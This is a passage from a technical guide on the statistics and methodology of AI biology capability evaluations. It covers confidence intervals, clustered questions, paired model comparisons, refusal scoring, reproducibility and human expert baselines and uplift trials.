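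Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, unless the evaluators want to study the model at that temperature. In the invented test, the model would then always pass or always fail each of the 80 uncertain questions. If those questions split evenly between passes and fails, the between-item variance would rise to 0.2475, and the standard error would stay at 3.5 points no matter how many runs the team made. The average score could also change. In one of Miller's examples, a true-or-false test, it rises from 67% to 75%.

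When a model answers multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, evaluators can sometimes read the probability it assigns to the correct option. This removes the within-item variance, but it doesn't work for open answers like those in the troubleshooting test.

### Accuracy on these questions or on questions like them

NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the institute's 2026 work on statistical models for evaluation, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the test's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger set of similar questions.

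The distinction changes the result of the invented test. For benchmark accuracy, only the variation between runs matters, so the standard error of a single run is √(0.10 ÷ 200), or 2.2 points, and the interval is 50.6% to 59.4%. The model is therefore better than 50% on these 200 questions, but the team can't be confident that it would be better than 50% on others. The institute's junior staff will ask new questions, so the institute needs the generalized figure. A team also needs repeated runs to calculate the narrower interval, because a single run can't show how much of the variance lies within questions.

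NIST also recommends considering a generalised linear mixed model, a method similar to item response theory. It often gives narrower intervals than simple averaging, but relies on more assumptions about the data. It also separates the variation between questions from the variation between runs of the same question. For example, a group of language models averaged about 83% on both a set of table puzzles and a set of logic puzzles. Their results varied less between runs of the same puzzle for the table set than for the logic set, but varied more from one table puzzle to the next. Extra runs would therefore be more useful for the logic puzzles, and extra questions for the table puzzles.

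All of these intervals account only for chance variation. If the test has poor content validity, the interval for generalized accuracy will be centred on the wrong number, and a narrow interval will make the score look more trustworthy than it is.

### How many questions a test needs

A team should work out the size of its test before writing the questions. It has to decide what difference it wants to detect and how much power it wants, meaning the chance of detecting that difference if it is real. To tell a true score of 55% from a threshold of 50% in a single run, with 80% power and the usual 95% interval, it needs:

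n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2475 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 780 independent questions

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With five runs of each question, the team would need about 530 questions, and even with unlimited runs it would need about 460. A single run of the actual 200 questions has about a 30% chance of showing that a model with a true score of 55% is above the threshold. The test could reliably detect a difference of about 10 points, so it works much better for a model that scores 35% or 65% than for one that scores 55%.

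Miller does a similar calculation for two models that differ by 3 points and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions. Few biology tests are that large, but a smaller one can be enough to detect a large difference. If the 322 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test are independent and GPT-6.2 Astra answered each once, its score has a standard error of roughly 2.7 points, which is small compared with its lead of nearly 40 points over the experts.

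### Groups of related questions

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Often they aren't, because a writer who has described one failed experiment in detail tends to ask several questions about it. If the model misinterprets the experiment, it may fail them all.

Suppose the 200 questions consist of 40 groups of five, each about a different experiment. The intraclass correlation, which an evaluator can also use to compare graders, here measures how alike the results within a group are. At 0, questions in the same group are no more alike than any others, and at 1, the model passes or fails the whole group together. For groups of equal size m, the corrected figure is approximately:

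clustered standard error = simple standard error × √(1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation)

With a correlation of 0.2, the standard error of one run rises from 3.5 to 4.7 points, and the interval widens to about 46–64%. The 200 questions provide only as much information as 111 independent ones. Five runs would lower the standard error only to about 4.3 points, because they can't make up for the small number of experiments. The team would need about 1,400 questions on 280 experiments to get back to 80% power in a single run.

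The effect can be larger in practice. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on real tests. The clustered error was three times the simple one on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 10% larger on another reading test. A team can't guess the size of the correction, so it should record which questions belong together and publish the number of groups next to the number of questions. The same applies to tests of specialised biological models. Five hundred slightly altered versions of one fluorescent protein are a single group, so results on them are weak evidence of how well a model would predict the brightness of unrelated proteins.

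Repeated runs of the same task also form a group. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology* reports results on 21 tasks in which agents draw conclusions from measurements of individual cells. Each system ran each task three times. The best system passed 16 of its 63 runs, or 25%, and the runner-up passed 14. If the 63 runs were independent, the best system's standard error would be 5.5 percentage points. If each task gave the same result all three times, there would be only 21 independent results, and the standard error would be 9.5 points. The true figure probably lies between these, and either is too large for a gap of two runs, about 3 points, to show which system is better.

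### Comparing two models on the same questions

Two models that answer the same questions usually find many of the same ones hard. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the difference between the models on each question. Suppose a second model, B, passes 94 of the 200 independent questions, 16 fewer than the original model, A:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 76 | 34 |
| A fails | 18 | 72 |

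Model A leads by 8 percentage points. If the team treats the two scores as unrelated, the standard error of this difference is 5.0 points, and the interval runs from −1.8 to 17.8 points, so A might not be better at all. But on the 148 questions where both models passed or both failed, there is no difference. The paired calculation is:

standard error = √(((34 + 18) ÷ 200 − 0.08²) ÷ 200) = 3.6 points

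With the paired method, the interval is 1.0 to 15.0 points, which excludes zero. The extra precision requires no new runs, and Miller recommends the method wherever it is practicable. It can be used to compare models from two companies only if both publish their results for each question, though they can identify the questions by coded numbers.

Pairing doesn't make either model's score more precise. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), an analysis of 54 models on 1,117 tasks, explains that a task's general difficulty cancels out when models are compared under the same conditions, but still affects their absolute scores. A fixed 50% threshold applies to an absolute score, so the team could be fairly sure that A is better than B without knowing whether A is above the threshold.

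Comparing results question by question also shows differences that totals don't show. In LatchBio's test, GPT-5.5 passed 10 of 63 runs with each of two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools), but it solved different tasks with each.

### Success once, on average or every time

A team that runs a test several times also has to choose what counts as success. If the model in the invented test makes five attempts at every question, it will pass about 74% of the questions at least once and about 36% all five times, while its average stays at 55%. If teams don't specify which of these numbers they are reporting, one report could make the model look twice as capable as another report on the same answers.

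For a question with pass rate p, the chance of at least one pass in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of passing every time is pᵏ. The team has to apply these formulas to each question and then average the results. Applying them to the overall score of 55% with k = 5 would give 98% and 5%, which would be correct only if every question had a 55% pass rate, but the model always fails 50 of the questions. Estimating each question's pass rate takes many runs, so *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proposes a statistical model for estimating such measures from only a few runs.

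The right measure depends on the user. Someone who can easily check each answer benefits from repeated attempts, so how often at least one attempt succeeds is relevant, and a safety evaluation may need this measure for the same reason. A technician who can't tell a good diagnosis from a bad one will do about as well as the model's average success rate. If the institute wants to use the model without supervision, it should look at how often all attempts succeed.

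Failure on every attempt needs particular care. Suppose an agent tries ten times to plan a routine DNA assembly and always fails. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the team were certain that the agent can never succeed. The team can instead ask how high the true success rate could be before ten failures in a row became unlikely:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

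This is a one-sided 95% upper bound. An agent that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row about once in twenty tries. The team would need 59 failures without a success to bring the bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. Low rates can matter if a user can keep trying. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts in an evaluation, but a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts. The bound applies only to the setup that the team tested.

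### Repeated runs in GeneBench

*GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) reports unusually detailed results from repeated runs of AI agents. In its 103 problems, agents analyze simulated but messy data, mostly from genetics, to reach a conclusion such as how strongly a gene variant affects cholesterol. Each model attempted each problem 14 to 60 times, with an average of 28.7.

GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 25.0% over an average of about 54 runs per problem, with a 95% interval of 18.5% to 31.9%. The interval is wide even after more than 5,000 runs because there are only 103 problems. The standard error is about 3.4 points, compared with about 4.3 for a single run per problem. Li and Ho calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the problems, and then the runs within each problem, so it includes variation between problems and between runs.

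The average also doesn't show how uneven the results were. GPT-5.5 never solved 41.7% of the problems, but it solved 24.3% of the problems at least half the time, including one that it solved on every run. If it failed a problem 54 times without a success, its true success rate on that problem could still be as high as 5.4%.

The share of problems that a model never solves depends on how many times it is run on each one. GPT-5.5 Pro had a higher average than GPT-5.5, at 33.2%, but left more of the problems unsolved, at 49.5%. It was run only about 20 times on each problem, fewer than GPT-5.5, so it had fewer chances to solve the hard ones at least once. A fair comparison would use the same number of runs for both models.

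### Consistent answers can be wrong

*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) tested whether agreement between runs is a sign of accuracy. In one task, seven language models each read 18 papers on how calcium binds to a heart protein, and extracted measurements and experimental conditions five times. Across the models, 76.4% of the values were right in all five runs, 19.2% were right in only some, and 4.4% were wrong in all five. A report could therefore give the models' accuracy as 76% or 96%, depending on whether a value had to be right in every run or in at least one.

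A single run could be very misleading. Kimi K2.6 scored 95.2% in one run and between 78.4% and 80.2% in the other four. Ranked by its best run, it came second of the seven models. When Romanov and colleagues counted a value as correct only if at least three of the five runs got it right, Kimi came sixth. They recommend running an evaluation at least five times and reporting this majority score. The majority score suits a user who will ask five times and take the most common answer, but it doesn't measure how often a single answer will be right. For example, a model that gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time will get it right in at least three of five runs about 68% of the time.

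In another task, the models decided whether ten papers on brain organoids, small clusters of brain tissue grown in a laboratory, met 23 reporting criteria. Two reviewers with doctoral-level training made the same judgements. They agreed with each other on 79.1% of them, and the researchers used only those cases to check the models:

| Split among a model's five runs | Majority answer matched the reviewers |
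|---|---|
| 5–0 | 93.2% |
| 4–1 | 65.0% |
| 3–2 | 55.2% |

Disagreement between runs was therefore a useful warning. A 3–2 majority was right only slightly more than half the time, and even one differing run made the majority answer much less likely to be right. But 6.8% of the unanimous answers still differed from the answer both reviewers gave, and the results would probably be worse on harder judgements, because cases on which the reviewers disagreed were excluded.

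Repetition exposes random mistakes, but a model that has learned an incorrect fact or consistently misreads a term will repeat its mistake. In the invented test, the model fails the same 50 questions in every run. Asking different models is a better check, provided they don't share the mistake. In the organoid task, the majority answer from five runs of one model matched the reviewers 89.2% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority answer from five different models.

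Agreement between models also exposed errors in the answer key. In the calcium task, almost all the models disagreed with the reference data in the same places. Romanov and colleagues found a wrong conversion factor, an incorrect temperature and several misplaced magnesium values in the data.

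## Controlling the system setup and reproducing results elsewhere

Repeating a test shows how much its score varies by chance, but only if nothing else changes between runs. If someone edits the prompt or the provider updates the model partway through, the results no longer describe one system. The team therefore has to settle the setup before the first run, keep it unchanged, and record it in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it.

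The team should first decide which system it is testing. NTI distinguishes between evaluating an underlying model, a configured system and a set of safeguards. The institute with the troubleshooting test wants to know what help its junior staff would get, so it should test the product they would use, with the same search tool and filters. A developer that wants to know the most a model can do should give the model good tools and turn the filters off. The institute and the developer could publish widely different scores under the same model name.

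### What to fix and record

A configuration record lists every part of the setup that could change the score.

| Part of the setup | How it can change the score | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | The provider updates the model without changing its name, or serves a compressed copy | Exact version, provider and dates of access |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | Naming the field or the right software gives the model a hint | Full text and every later change |
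| Reasoning effort | At a low setting, the model answers before checking its work | The setting used and the highest one available |
| Sampling settings | A different temperature can change the average as well as the spread | Actual values, including the provider's defaults |
| Token and time budget | The model runs out partway and submits nothing | The limits, and how many runs hit them |
| Tools | A good sequence-analysis program makes up for a model's weakness | Each tool, its version and any internet access |
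| Scaffold | The software cuts off long outputs, so the agent misses part of its data | The code and its version |
| Active safeguards | A filter blocks a harmless question | Which filters were on, and who ran them |
| Databases and other software | A gene gets a new name, or a program's default changes | Version numbers and a saved copy of the data |

Evaluators can easily overlook the budget. Suppose the team limits each answer in the invented test to 500 tokens, and the limit cuts off 15 answers that would have passed. The model then passes 95 questions instead of 110, and the team wrongly concludes that it lacks the capability. If the team reports how many answers hit the limit, readers can see that the budget may have lowered the score.

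Live databases make results hard to reproduce because they change between evaluations and agents don't always query them the same way. The blog post *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?* by acribbs describes an Anthropic case study in which models retrieved the same dataset in three different ways on three identical runs. If the database had also changed between runs, nobody could have told whether that change or the retrieval method caused a difference in the results. A team that uses a saved copy of the database can rule out changes to the data as the cause.

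Few developers publish all of this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that none of the three reports it examined, all from spring 2025, gave full details of elicitation. In *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue from their own evaluations that people who test agents also often leave out important details. These are their choices about how to define, design, run, score and document a test, which affect what its results imply about risk. The paper therefore calls such tests promising but "interpretation-sensitive", and advises policymakers to read the results with caution.

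### Finding one correct answer or all of them

The answer format is also part of the setup, and it can affect whether a test shows a difference between models. In its 2025 report on the o3 model, OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which a model picks a single correct option. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, which suggested no improvement in virology. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which a model must find every correct option. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

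*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that the easier version may have been saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the two models. The 9-point gap on the harder version is probably not due to chance. If the 322 questions are independent and each model answered them once, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 points, less than half the gap.

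Requiring every correct option also magnifies small differences between models. If each question has five options, a model that judges each option correctly 85% of the time gets all five right on 44% of the questions (0.85⁵). A model that judges each option correctly 81% of the time gets all five right on only 35%.

The two versions are not perfectly comparable, because OpenAI used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not ignored it. But a reader who compared o3's 59% with a later model's score on the harder version would have badly misjudged the progress between the two models.

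A model can also lose marks because it writes its answer in the wrong format. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* says that two models sometimes gave badly formatted answers to multiple-choice questions. Meta treated this as a flaw of the test format and used a language model to extract the answers before scoring. This is reasonable if every model gets the same treatment, but the extracting model could turn an ambiguous answer into a correct one. Publishing the scores before and after extraction would show how much extraction changes them.

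### How much effort to put into elicitation

Evaluators who want to know what a model can do have to decide which of its failures to fix. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, divides the causes of failure into three kinds (METR, 2024). Spurious bottlenecks, such as a missing database password, are easy to fix and don't reflect a real limit. Real bottlenecks, such as a model's inability to interpret a gel, have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs have an easy fix that may cause problems on other tasks. For example, a prompt that tells the model always to suspect the enzyme might help on DNA-copying tasks but hurt on cell-growth tasks.

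METR recommends fixing every spurious bottleneck, even one that first appears during the final test. The team can repair the cause and run the task again, patch the individual failure, or count the run as a success. The last option is risky because it assumes the model would have completed the rest of the task. For real bottlenecks, METR recommends a good-faith effort to improve the model's performance on a development set, a separate group of tasks for trying out prompts and tools. It advises against correcting the real failures that remain in the final test.

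Choosing the prompt on separate tasks prevents the team from mistaking luck for better elicitation. Suppose the team tries ten prompts on the 200 test questions and reports the best result. Even if all ten are equally good, the best will score about 7 passes above the average because results in the invented test vary between runs. A model that averages 95 passes would then appear to pass 102 and cross the threshold. If the team instead chooses the prompt on 50 other questions and runs the 200 test questions once, luck is no more likely to raise the score than to lower it.

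The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns against both too little elicitation and overfitting to the test. It asks evaluators to document each change, why they made it and how it affected the results. For comparisons between models, it recommends always keeping the rubric and graders the same, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to measure what each model can do. A prompt that suits one model may limit another's performance. The team should still spend similar effort on each model, because spending ten hours on one and one hour on another would bias the comparison.

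Better elicitation may always reveal more capability, so the team should decide beforehand when to stop, for example after five sensible changes in a row bring no improvement on the development questions. It should also report the hours it spent on elicitation, so that readers can judge how strongly a low score indicates low capability.

### Separating biology from tool use

An agent may fail a biology task because it doesn't know the biology or because it can't run the code. *Same Biology, Different Scores*, a 2026 conference paper, tried to separate these causes with a set of nine agentic biosecurity tasks. The set includes two matched pairs, which cover molecular biology and biosecurity reasoning. Both tasks in a pair test the same scientific content, but only one requires code.

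Some leading models scored near the maximum without code and near zero when they had to run code. The ranking of models could also change, so which model appears better at biology could depend on whether the test involves code. Tools didn't always help, and they could worsen results on tasks that mainly required reasoning. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary, and two pairs of tasks are too few to show how large the effect is in biology tests generally.

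The distinction matters most when a team wants to rule a capability out. If a model knows the science and fails only at the code, a user who can program or the next scaffold may make up for that. The low score would then be weak evidence that the model adds little. Tests can also err in the other direction, because good tools may hide a difference in knowledge. Meta gives this warning about its own results on two tests that provided high-quality tools.

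The choice of scaffold can also change which model looks better. *BioSecBench-Function* (Wang, Xu and colleagues) tested agents on 111 tasks that require drawing conclusions from biological data. Under Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, Claude Opus 5 passed 50.3% of its gradable attempts, compared with about 37% for the older Opus 4.8. Under another scaffold, PI, Opus 5 was slightly behind, with 43% compared with about 45%. Chance may explain part of this change, since there are only 111 tasks. The scores also leave out refusals, and the models refused different questions under different scaffolds, so the scores don't all cover the same mix of questions.

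### Moving scBench to other software

Even when two teams use the same questions and marking rules, differences in software can change the scores. In LatchBio's scBench, an agent receives measurements from individual cells and has to complete tasks such as filtering out low-quality cells. The benchmark has 394 tasks, 30 of them public. A programmer rebuilt the public tasks in Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and then investigated why the scores differed.

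| | Original software | First version in Inspect | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | Agents usually ran a whole script at once | Every call started afresh | Agents lost data they had already loaded |
| System prompt | Neutral | Named bioinformatics and listed useful software | Agents got a hint |
| Limit on length | 100 steps, or about 200 messages | 100 messages | Long analyses ended early |
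| Output from tools | Up to about one megabyte | Cut off at 16 kilobytes | Agents worked from incomplete tables |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 50% of the tasks in the original software and 30% in Inspect. This 20-point difference was larger than the 13-point gap between the best and worst of the three models the programmer compared in Inspect. With 30 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 9 points, so some of the difference could be due to chance. But when the programmer ran the original agent inside Inspect, the scores moved closer together, which suggests the software was at least partly responsible.

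The rule for collecting answers also affected the results. The original test requires the agent to save its answer in a file and gives no marks for one that appears only in the chat. When the programmer briefly accepted answers from the chat as well, the pass rate rose by about 10%. The file is necessary if a laboratory wants to feed the agent's output into another program, but not if a team only wants to know whether the agent can find the answer.

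### How to score refusals

*Same Biology, Different Scores* found that models sometimes refused a task when they had access to tools but answered it without them. A program that marks refusals wrong would count this as a loss of ability. Refusals may also not come from the model itself. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* measures how well agents recognise biological risks and when they refuse. The most common cause of refusal was a filter that the provider applied before the agent began to reason.

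The team should put each attempt into one of four categories: correct, wrong, refused or technical failure. It should also record whether each refusal came from the model or a filter. Before the run, the team should set a rule for partial refusals. If a model explains the general problem but declines to give the last step, some graders will mark the answer wrong and others will mark it refused, unless the rubric specifies which label to use.

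The number to use depends on the question. Suppose a different model takes the invented test, passes 90 questions, fails 90 and refuses 20:

| Treatment of refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 45% (90 out of 200) |
| Leave them out | 50% (90 out of 180) |
| Assume that the model could have passed them all | 55% (110 out of 200) |

The institute should use 45% if its staff would meet the same refusals, because a refusal doesn't help them. A team that wants to rule the capability out can't use 45%, because the model may be able to answer the questions it refused. That team should use 55%, which isn't below the threshold, or retest the refused questions on a version of the model without safeguards.

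Excluding refusals from the score can favour a model that refuses difficult questions. In one category of BioSecBench-Function, Opus 4.8 passed every scored attempt under PI but 58% under Claude Code, because it attempted and failed tasks there that it had refused under PI. Across the whole benchmark, Opus 5 under Claude Code came first when Wang and colleagues excluded refusals. When they counted refusals as failures, it fell to 42.3%, behind Grok 4.6 at 44.1%. Opus 5 had refused 17% of its attempts in that setup and Grok 0.6%.

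Wang and colleagues prefer to exclude refusals, because a model's ability can be measured only on questions it attempts and because refusing is sometimes correct. They acknowledge that this distorts scores and that no simple correction fixes it. A team comparing two models can add a third score that covers only the questions both attempted. This comparison is fairer, but it may leave out the most sensitive questions.

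If a model refuses every task, the test measures its safeguards rather than its capability. This happened with three of the six models in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, a test of whether language models can operate specialised protein-design software. The right entry for such a model is "not measured", because a zero would look like evidence of inability.

### Checking an agent's environment

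An agent works in an environment of files, programs and databases, and a fault in any of them can make the task impossible or far too easy. Before testing a model, the team should run a reference solution, which is a script written by a competent biologist that completes the task. The script must run with the same files, time limit and permissions as the agent. If it fails, the cause may be a missing program or an overly strict grader. Since software and databases change, the team should repeat this check before every new evaluation.

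The team should also run a null agent, which does nothing or submits an empty file, and confirm that it fails. Another version gives the same simple answer every time. Suppose a task asks which of 1,000 genes are more active in one cell sample than in another, and the grader counts the share of genes that the agent labels correctly. If only 50 genes differ, an agent that answers "none" scores 95% without opening the data. The grader should instead measure how many of the 50 genes the agent finds and how many other genes it wrongly includes.

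One reference solution isn't enough when biologists could reasonably use different methods. Suppose a task asks how many cells remain after removing damaged ones, and one accepted cut-off leaves 5,200 cells while another leaves 5,050. If the reference answer is 5,200 and the grader allows an error of 1%, it will fail a biologist who used the second cut-off. The team can state the cut-off in the task or accept a wider range, though not one so wide that a wrong method passes. Having a second biologist solve the task independently is a good way to find such problems.

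Some faults appear only when an agent runs, so people also need to read transcripts, the logs of what each agent did. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) warns that a correct answer can hide an invalid method, as when an agent gives an acceptable diagnosis after choosing the wrong imaging tool. It recommends judging observable actions and results, because nobody can verify a model's account of its own reasoning. An agent might also get the answer from a file left in the environment or from memory of the published result. *ReproBAIT* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build biological AI tools, used language models to screen transcripts for signs of memorisation.

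Transcripts can also show whether failures come from scientific errors or technical problems. The programmer who moved scBench labelled 60 logs from the original software, 26 of which were successes. Some logs got more than one label. Twenty had trouble loading data and 13 had trouble importing software, while only 8 had simply reached a wrong answer. In BioSecBench-Function, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found errors of scientific judgement. One task gave two equally valid measurements of each protein's stability, which should have been averaged. In one failed run, Opus 4.8 invented a rule for always taking the lower one. They read only selected runs, so they can't say how common such errors were.

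It is sometimes unclear whether a difficulty belongs in the task. Some scBench files have an extension that suggests a standard format, but their contents are arranged differently. Some agents noticed this and opened the files another way, while others kept retrying the standard command. Only about a quarter of attempts succeeded. The difficulty is fair if the claim is that an agent can handle messy laboratory files, but it is a spurious bottleneck if the claim is only about interpreting cells.

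As with faulty questions, the team should review a random sample of successful runs as well as failed ones, or it will miss cases where the agent earned marks by taking a shortcut.

### How a second team reproduces a result

A second team can learn more by reproducing a result in stages than by repeating everything at once. It can begin by regrading the first team's saved answers. If the score differs, the cause is the grading. It can then run the original software on the same model to test whether the result holds on a different day and account. Finally, it can rebuild the setup from the written description alone. If the original software reproduces the score and the rebuilt version doesn't, the description is incomplete.

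The teams should agree in advance how close the scores must be. In the invented test, two runs of the same system would differ by chance by no more than about 12 passes 95% of the time. A second team's score of 104 would be consistent with the original 110, but 97 would be just outside the range. To find the cause of a gap that large, the second team can compare results question by question and then restore one original component at a time, such as the prompt or the token limit. If restoring the prompt brings the score back to 109, the prompt is the likely cause, and another run or two can confirm it.

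Repeating an evaluation can be inexpensive. Wang and colleagues ran each setup about 333 times, or three times per task. Opus 5 under Claude Code cost an average of $1.34 per run, so repeating those runs would cost around $450, plus staff time.

Access to the model is often a bigger obstacle. When a provider retires a model, nobody outside the company can run it again, although a second team can still regrade saved answers and read saved transcripts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its files, so anyone can keep a copy, and evaluators can include the same model in every evaluation as a fixed reference. If its score changes from one year to the next, the cause must be the test or the software.

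Private questions can also prevent a second team from reproducing a result. The owner can let that team run the test on the owner's computers without giving it a copy of the questions, or the team can write its own questions to the same specification. New questions also test whether the result holds beyond the original set, but a different score is harder to interpret because the two sets may differ in difficulty.

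Developers also test versions that they never release, such as a model without safeguards. A second team that has only the public version will meet refusals and may get a much lower score, even if the original result was right. A record that gives only the model's name, or says only that the version was unreleased, is not enough to reproduce a result, because unreleased versions of the same model can differ. The two pre-release variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested had very different refusal rates.

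A second team would also want to replay an agent's run step by step, but developers don't always make this possible. *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (2026) lists one system whose agentic versions mostly matched conventional programs on six datasets, but notes that nobody had established whether the system's runs could be replayed.

Government institutes that want to test a model together face the same problems and would need to agree on a setup first. NTI's working group is developing methods for comparing biological evaluations across organisations and jurisdictions, and the International Network's guidance gives its ten members a shared procedure for automated tests. Two institutes could follow it by using the same rubric and grader, marking the same sample of answers to check that their marks agree, and then running the model separately. The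 guidance is less helpful for testing agents, because although it says that many of its practices still apply, it leaves the design of scaffolds and test environments to other documents, including NIST's guidance and a protocol from METR.

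## Comparing systems with people: expert baselines and uplift studies

The 50% threshold in the invented test comes from the experts' score, so it is also a measurement. To trust the comparison, a reader needs to know as much about how the team tested the people as about how it tested the model.

### What a human baseline needs

The team first has to define whom its experts represent. "Biologists with doctorates" is too vague for a test of routine troubleshooting, while another team could reuse "people who have run these procedures at least monthly for three years." Recruitment also affects the result. If the team invites 100 qualified people and 12 accept, those 12 may be unusually confident or simply have more free time, so the team should publish both numbers.

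Pay affects how hard people try. An expert paid a flat fee may guess at a question that needs twenty minutes of reading. A bonus for each correct answer encourages effort, but it also gives people a reason to consult a chatbot, so a team that pays bonuses should supervise the test.

The time and resources experts should get depend on the decision the comparison will inform. At the institute, the alternative to the model is a senior colleague who answers from memory in a few minutes, so a short limit is fair. A developer that wants to know whether a model exceeds expert ability should give the experts hours, a search engine and their own notes. In either case, the experts should answer the same questions as the model, in the same format, and graders should apply the same rubric to both sets of answers.

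The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks developers who report a human baseline to state how many people they tested, how they recruited them, what qualifications and resources those people had, and how the human test differed from the model's. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as the scores of earlier models.

Developers should also say which average of expert scores they use, because the choice can determine whether a model outscores the experts. If five experts score 10%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 70%, a model that scores 20% beats their median of 15% but falls below their mean of 25%. Reflection compares Beam with reference scores that exceed the median expert score on two biology tests and the mean expert score on a third.

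### The Virology Capabilities Test baseline

SecureBio had about three dozen leading experts answer portions of the Virology Capabilities Test, and they averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

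The experts' score of 22% is well above chance. They took the harder version, which requires selecting every correct option, and someone guessing on questions with five options would get only about 3% right.

Giving each person only part of the test lets experts work within their own specialities and keeps them from tiring. The baseline therefore supports the claim that a model does better than a typical specialist working alone for up to half an hour, but it can't show how one person would do on the whole test. If only one expert answers the questions on a topic and scores 10%, the questions may be hard or the expert may be weak, so several experts should answer each question.

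The baseline also doesn't show how well experts do together. Hindustan Times reports that recent models scored between 55% and 61%, about the same as teams of top virologists. A model can therefore score nearly three times as high as the average expert and only match a good team. The individual score may be the better comparison for a threat model that involves a lone novice, but the team's score is more relevant for one that involves a well-funded group.

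The baseline also has to match the version of the test the models take. Reflection gave its models only the 107 text questions from a newer, 279-question version. It compared their scores with the experts' score on those same questions, 21.1%, instead of the experts' average on the whole test.

### How expert scores changed the reading of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's biology and chemistry scores only with those of other Gemini models. Readers could see that it did somewhat better than its predecessors, but not how any of them compared with human experts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* added expert scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. This suggested that the model was at or above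 expert level, which matters much more for a decision about safeguards than its improvement over earlier models.

One of the added comparisons was unfair to the experts, as the paper acknowledges. On the virology test, Gemini had to pick a single correct option, while the experts had to find every correct one. With five options, random guessing would score 20% on Gemini's version, close to the 22% the experts scored on theirs. The expert scores still make the results easier to interpret, but the virology comparison is weak evidence that the model had reached expert level.

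### Whether a five-point lead is real

In the invented test, the model leads the experts by 5 points, 55% to 50%. Suppose a different expert answered each question, so that both scores rest on 200 separate results. Their standard errors are 3.52 and 3.54 points, and if the team treats the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(3.52² + 3.54²) ≈ 5.0 points

The 95% interval for the model's lead therefore runs from about −5 to +15 points. Because the interval includes both deficits and leads, the team can't tell whether the model is better than the experts.

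The model and the experts answered the same questions, so the team can use a paired comparison. If there are 75 questions that both passed, the interval narrows to about −3 to +13, which still includes zero.

Most teams can't recruit 200 experts, and using fewer makes the result less certain. Suppose ten experts each answered 20 questions. Some experts are better than others, so one person's 20 results are not fully independent. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1 within each expert's answers, the standard error of the experts' score rises from 3.5 to about 6.0 points, and the unpaired interval for the model's lead widens to about −9 to +19. Having the same ten people answer more questions would help only a little, so the team should recruit more experts.

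### Quality control in an uplift study

A model can beat experts on a test and still be little help to a person who doesn't know what to ask it. An uplift study directly measures how much a model helps people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as its main label for these studies because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

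*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' report on the Active Site trial, describes the quality control in enough detail to follow it step by step.

The first step is randomisation, which makes the groups alike except for chance differences. If participants chose their own group, the most enthusiastic might all choose AI. In this trial, an independent statistician assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The assignment program used a public source of random numbers at times the team had registered beforehand, so outsiders can check that nobody picked the groups by hand. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group.

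The team should also pre-register its main outcome, so that it can't measure several outcomes and report only the one that favours its hypothesis. Hong and colleagues chose completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. They later lowered the pass mark for the virus task because they had supplied too little material for the original mark to be realistic. They disclosed the change and made it before they knew who was in which group, so it is unlikely to have favoured either group.

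Next, the team works out how many people it needs. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect a difference that large. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and only 6.6% of the internet group finished. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 320 people per group to detect an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power, using the usual two-sided test at the 5% level.

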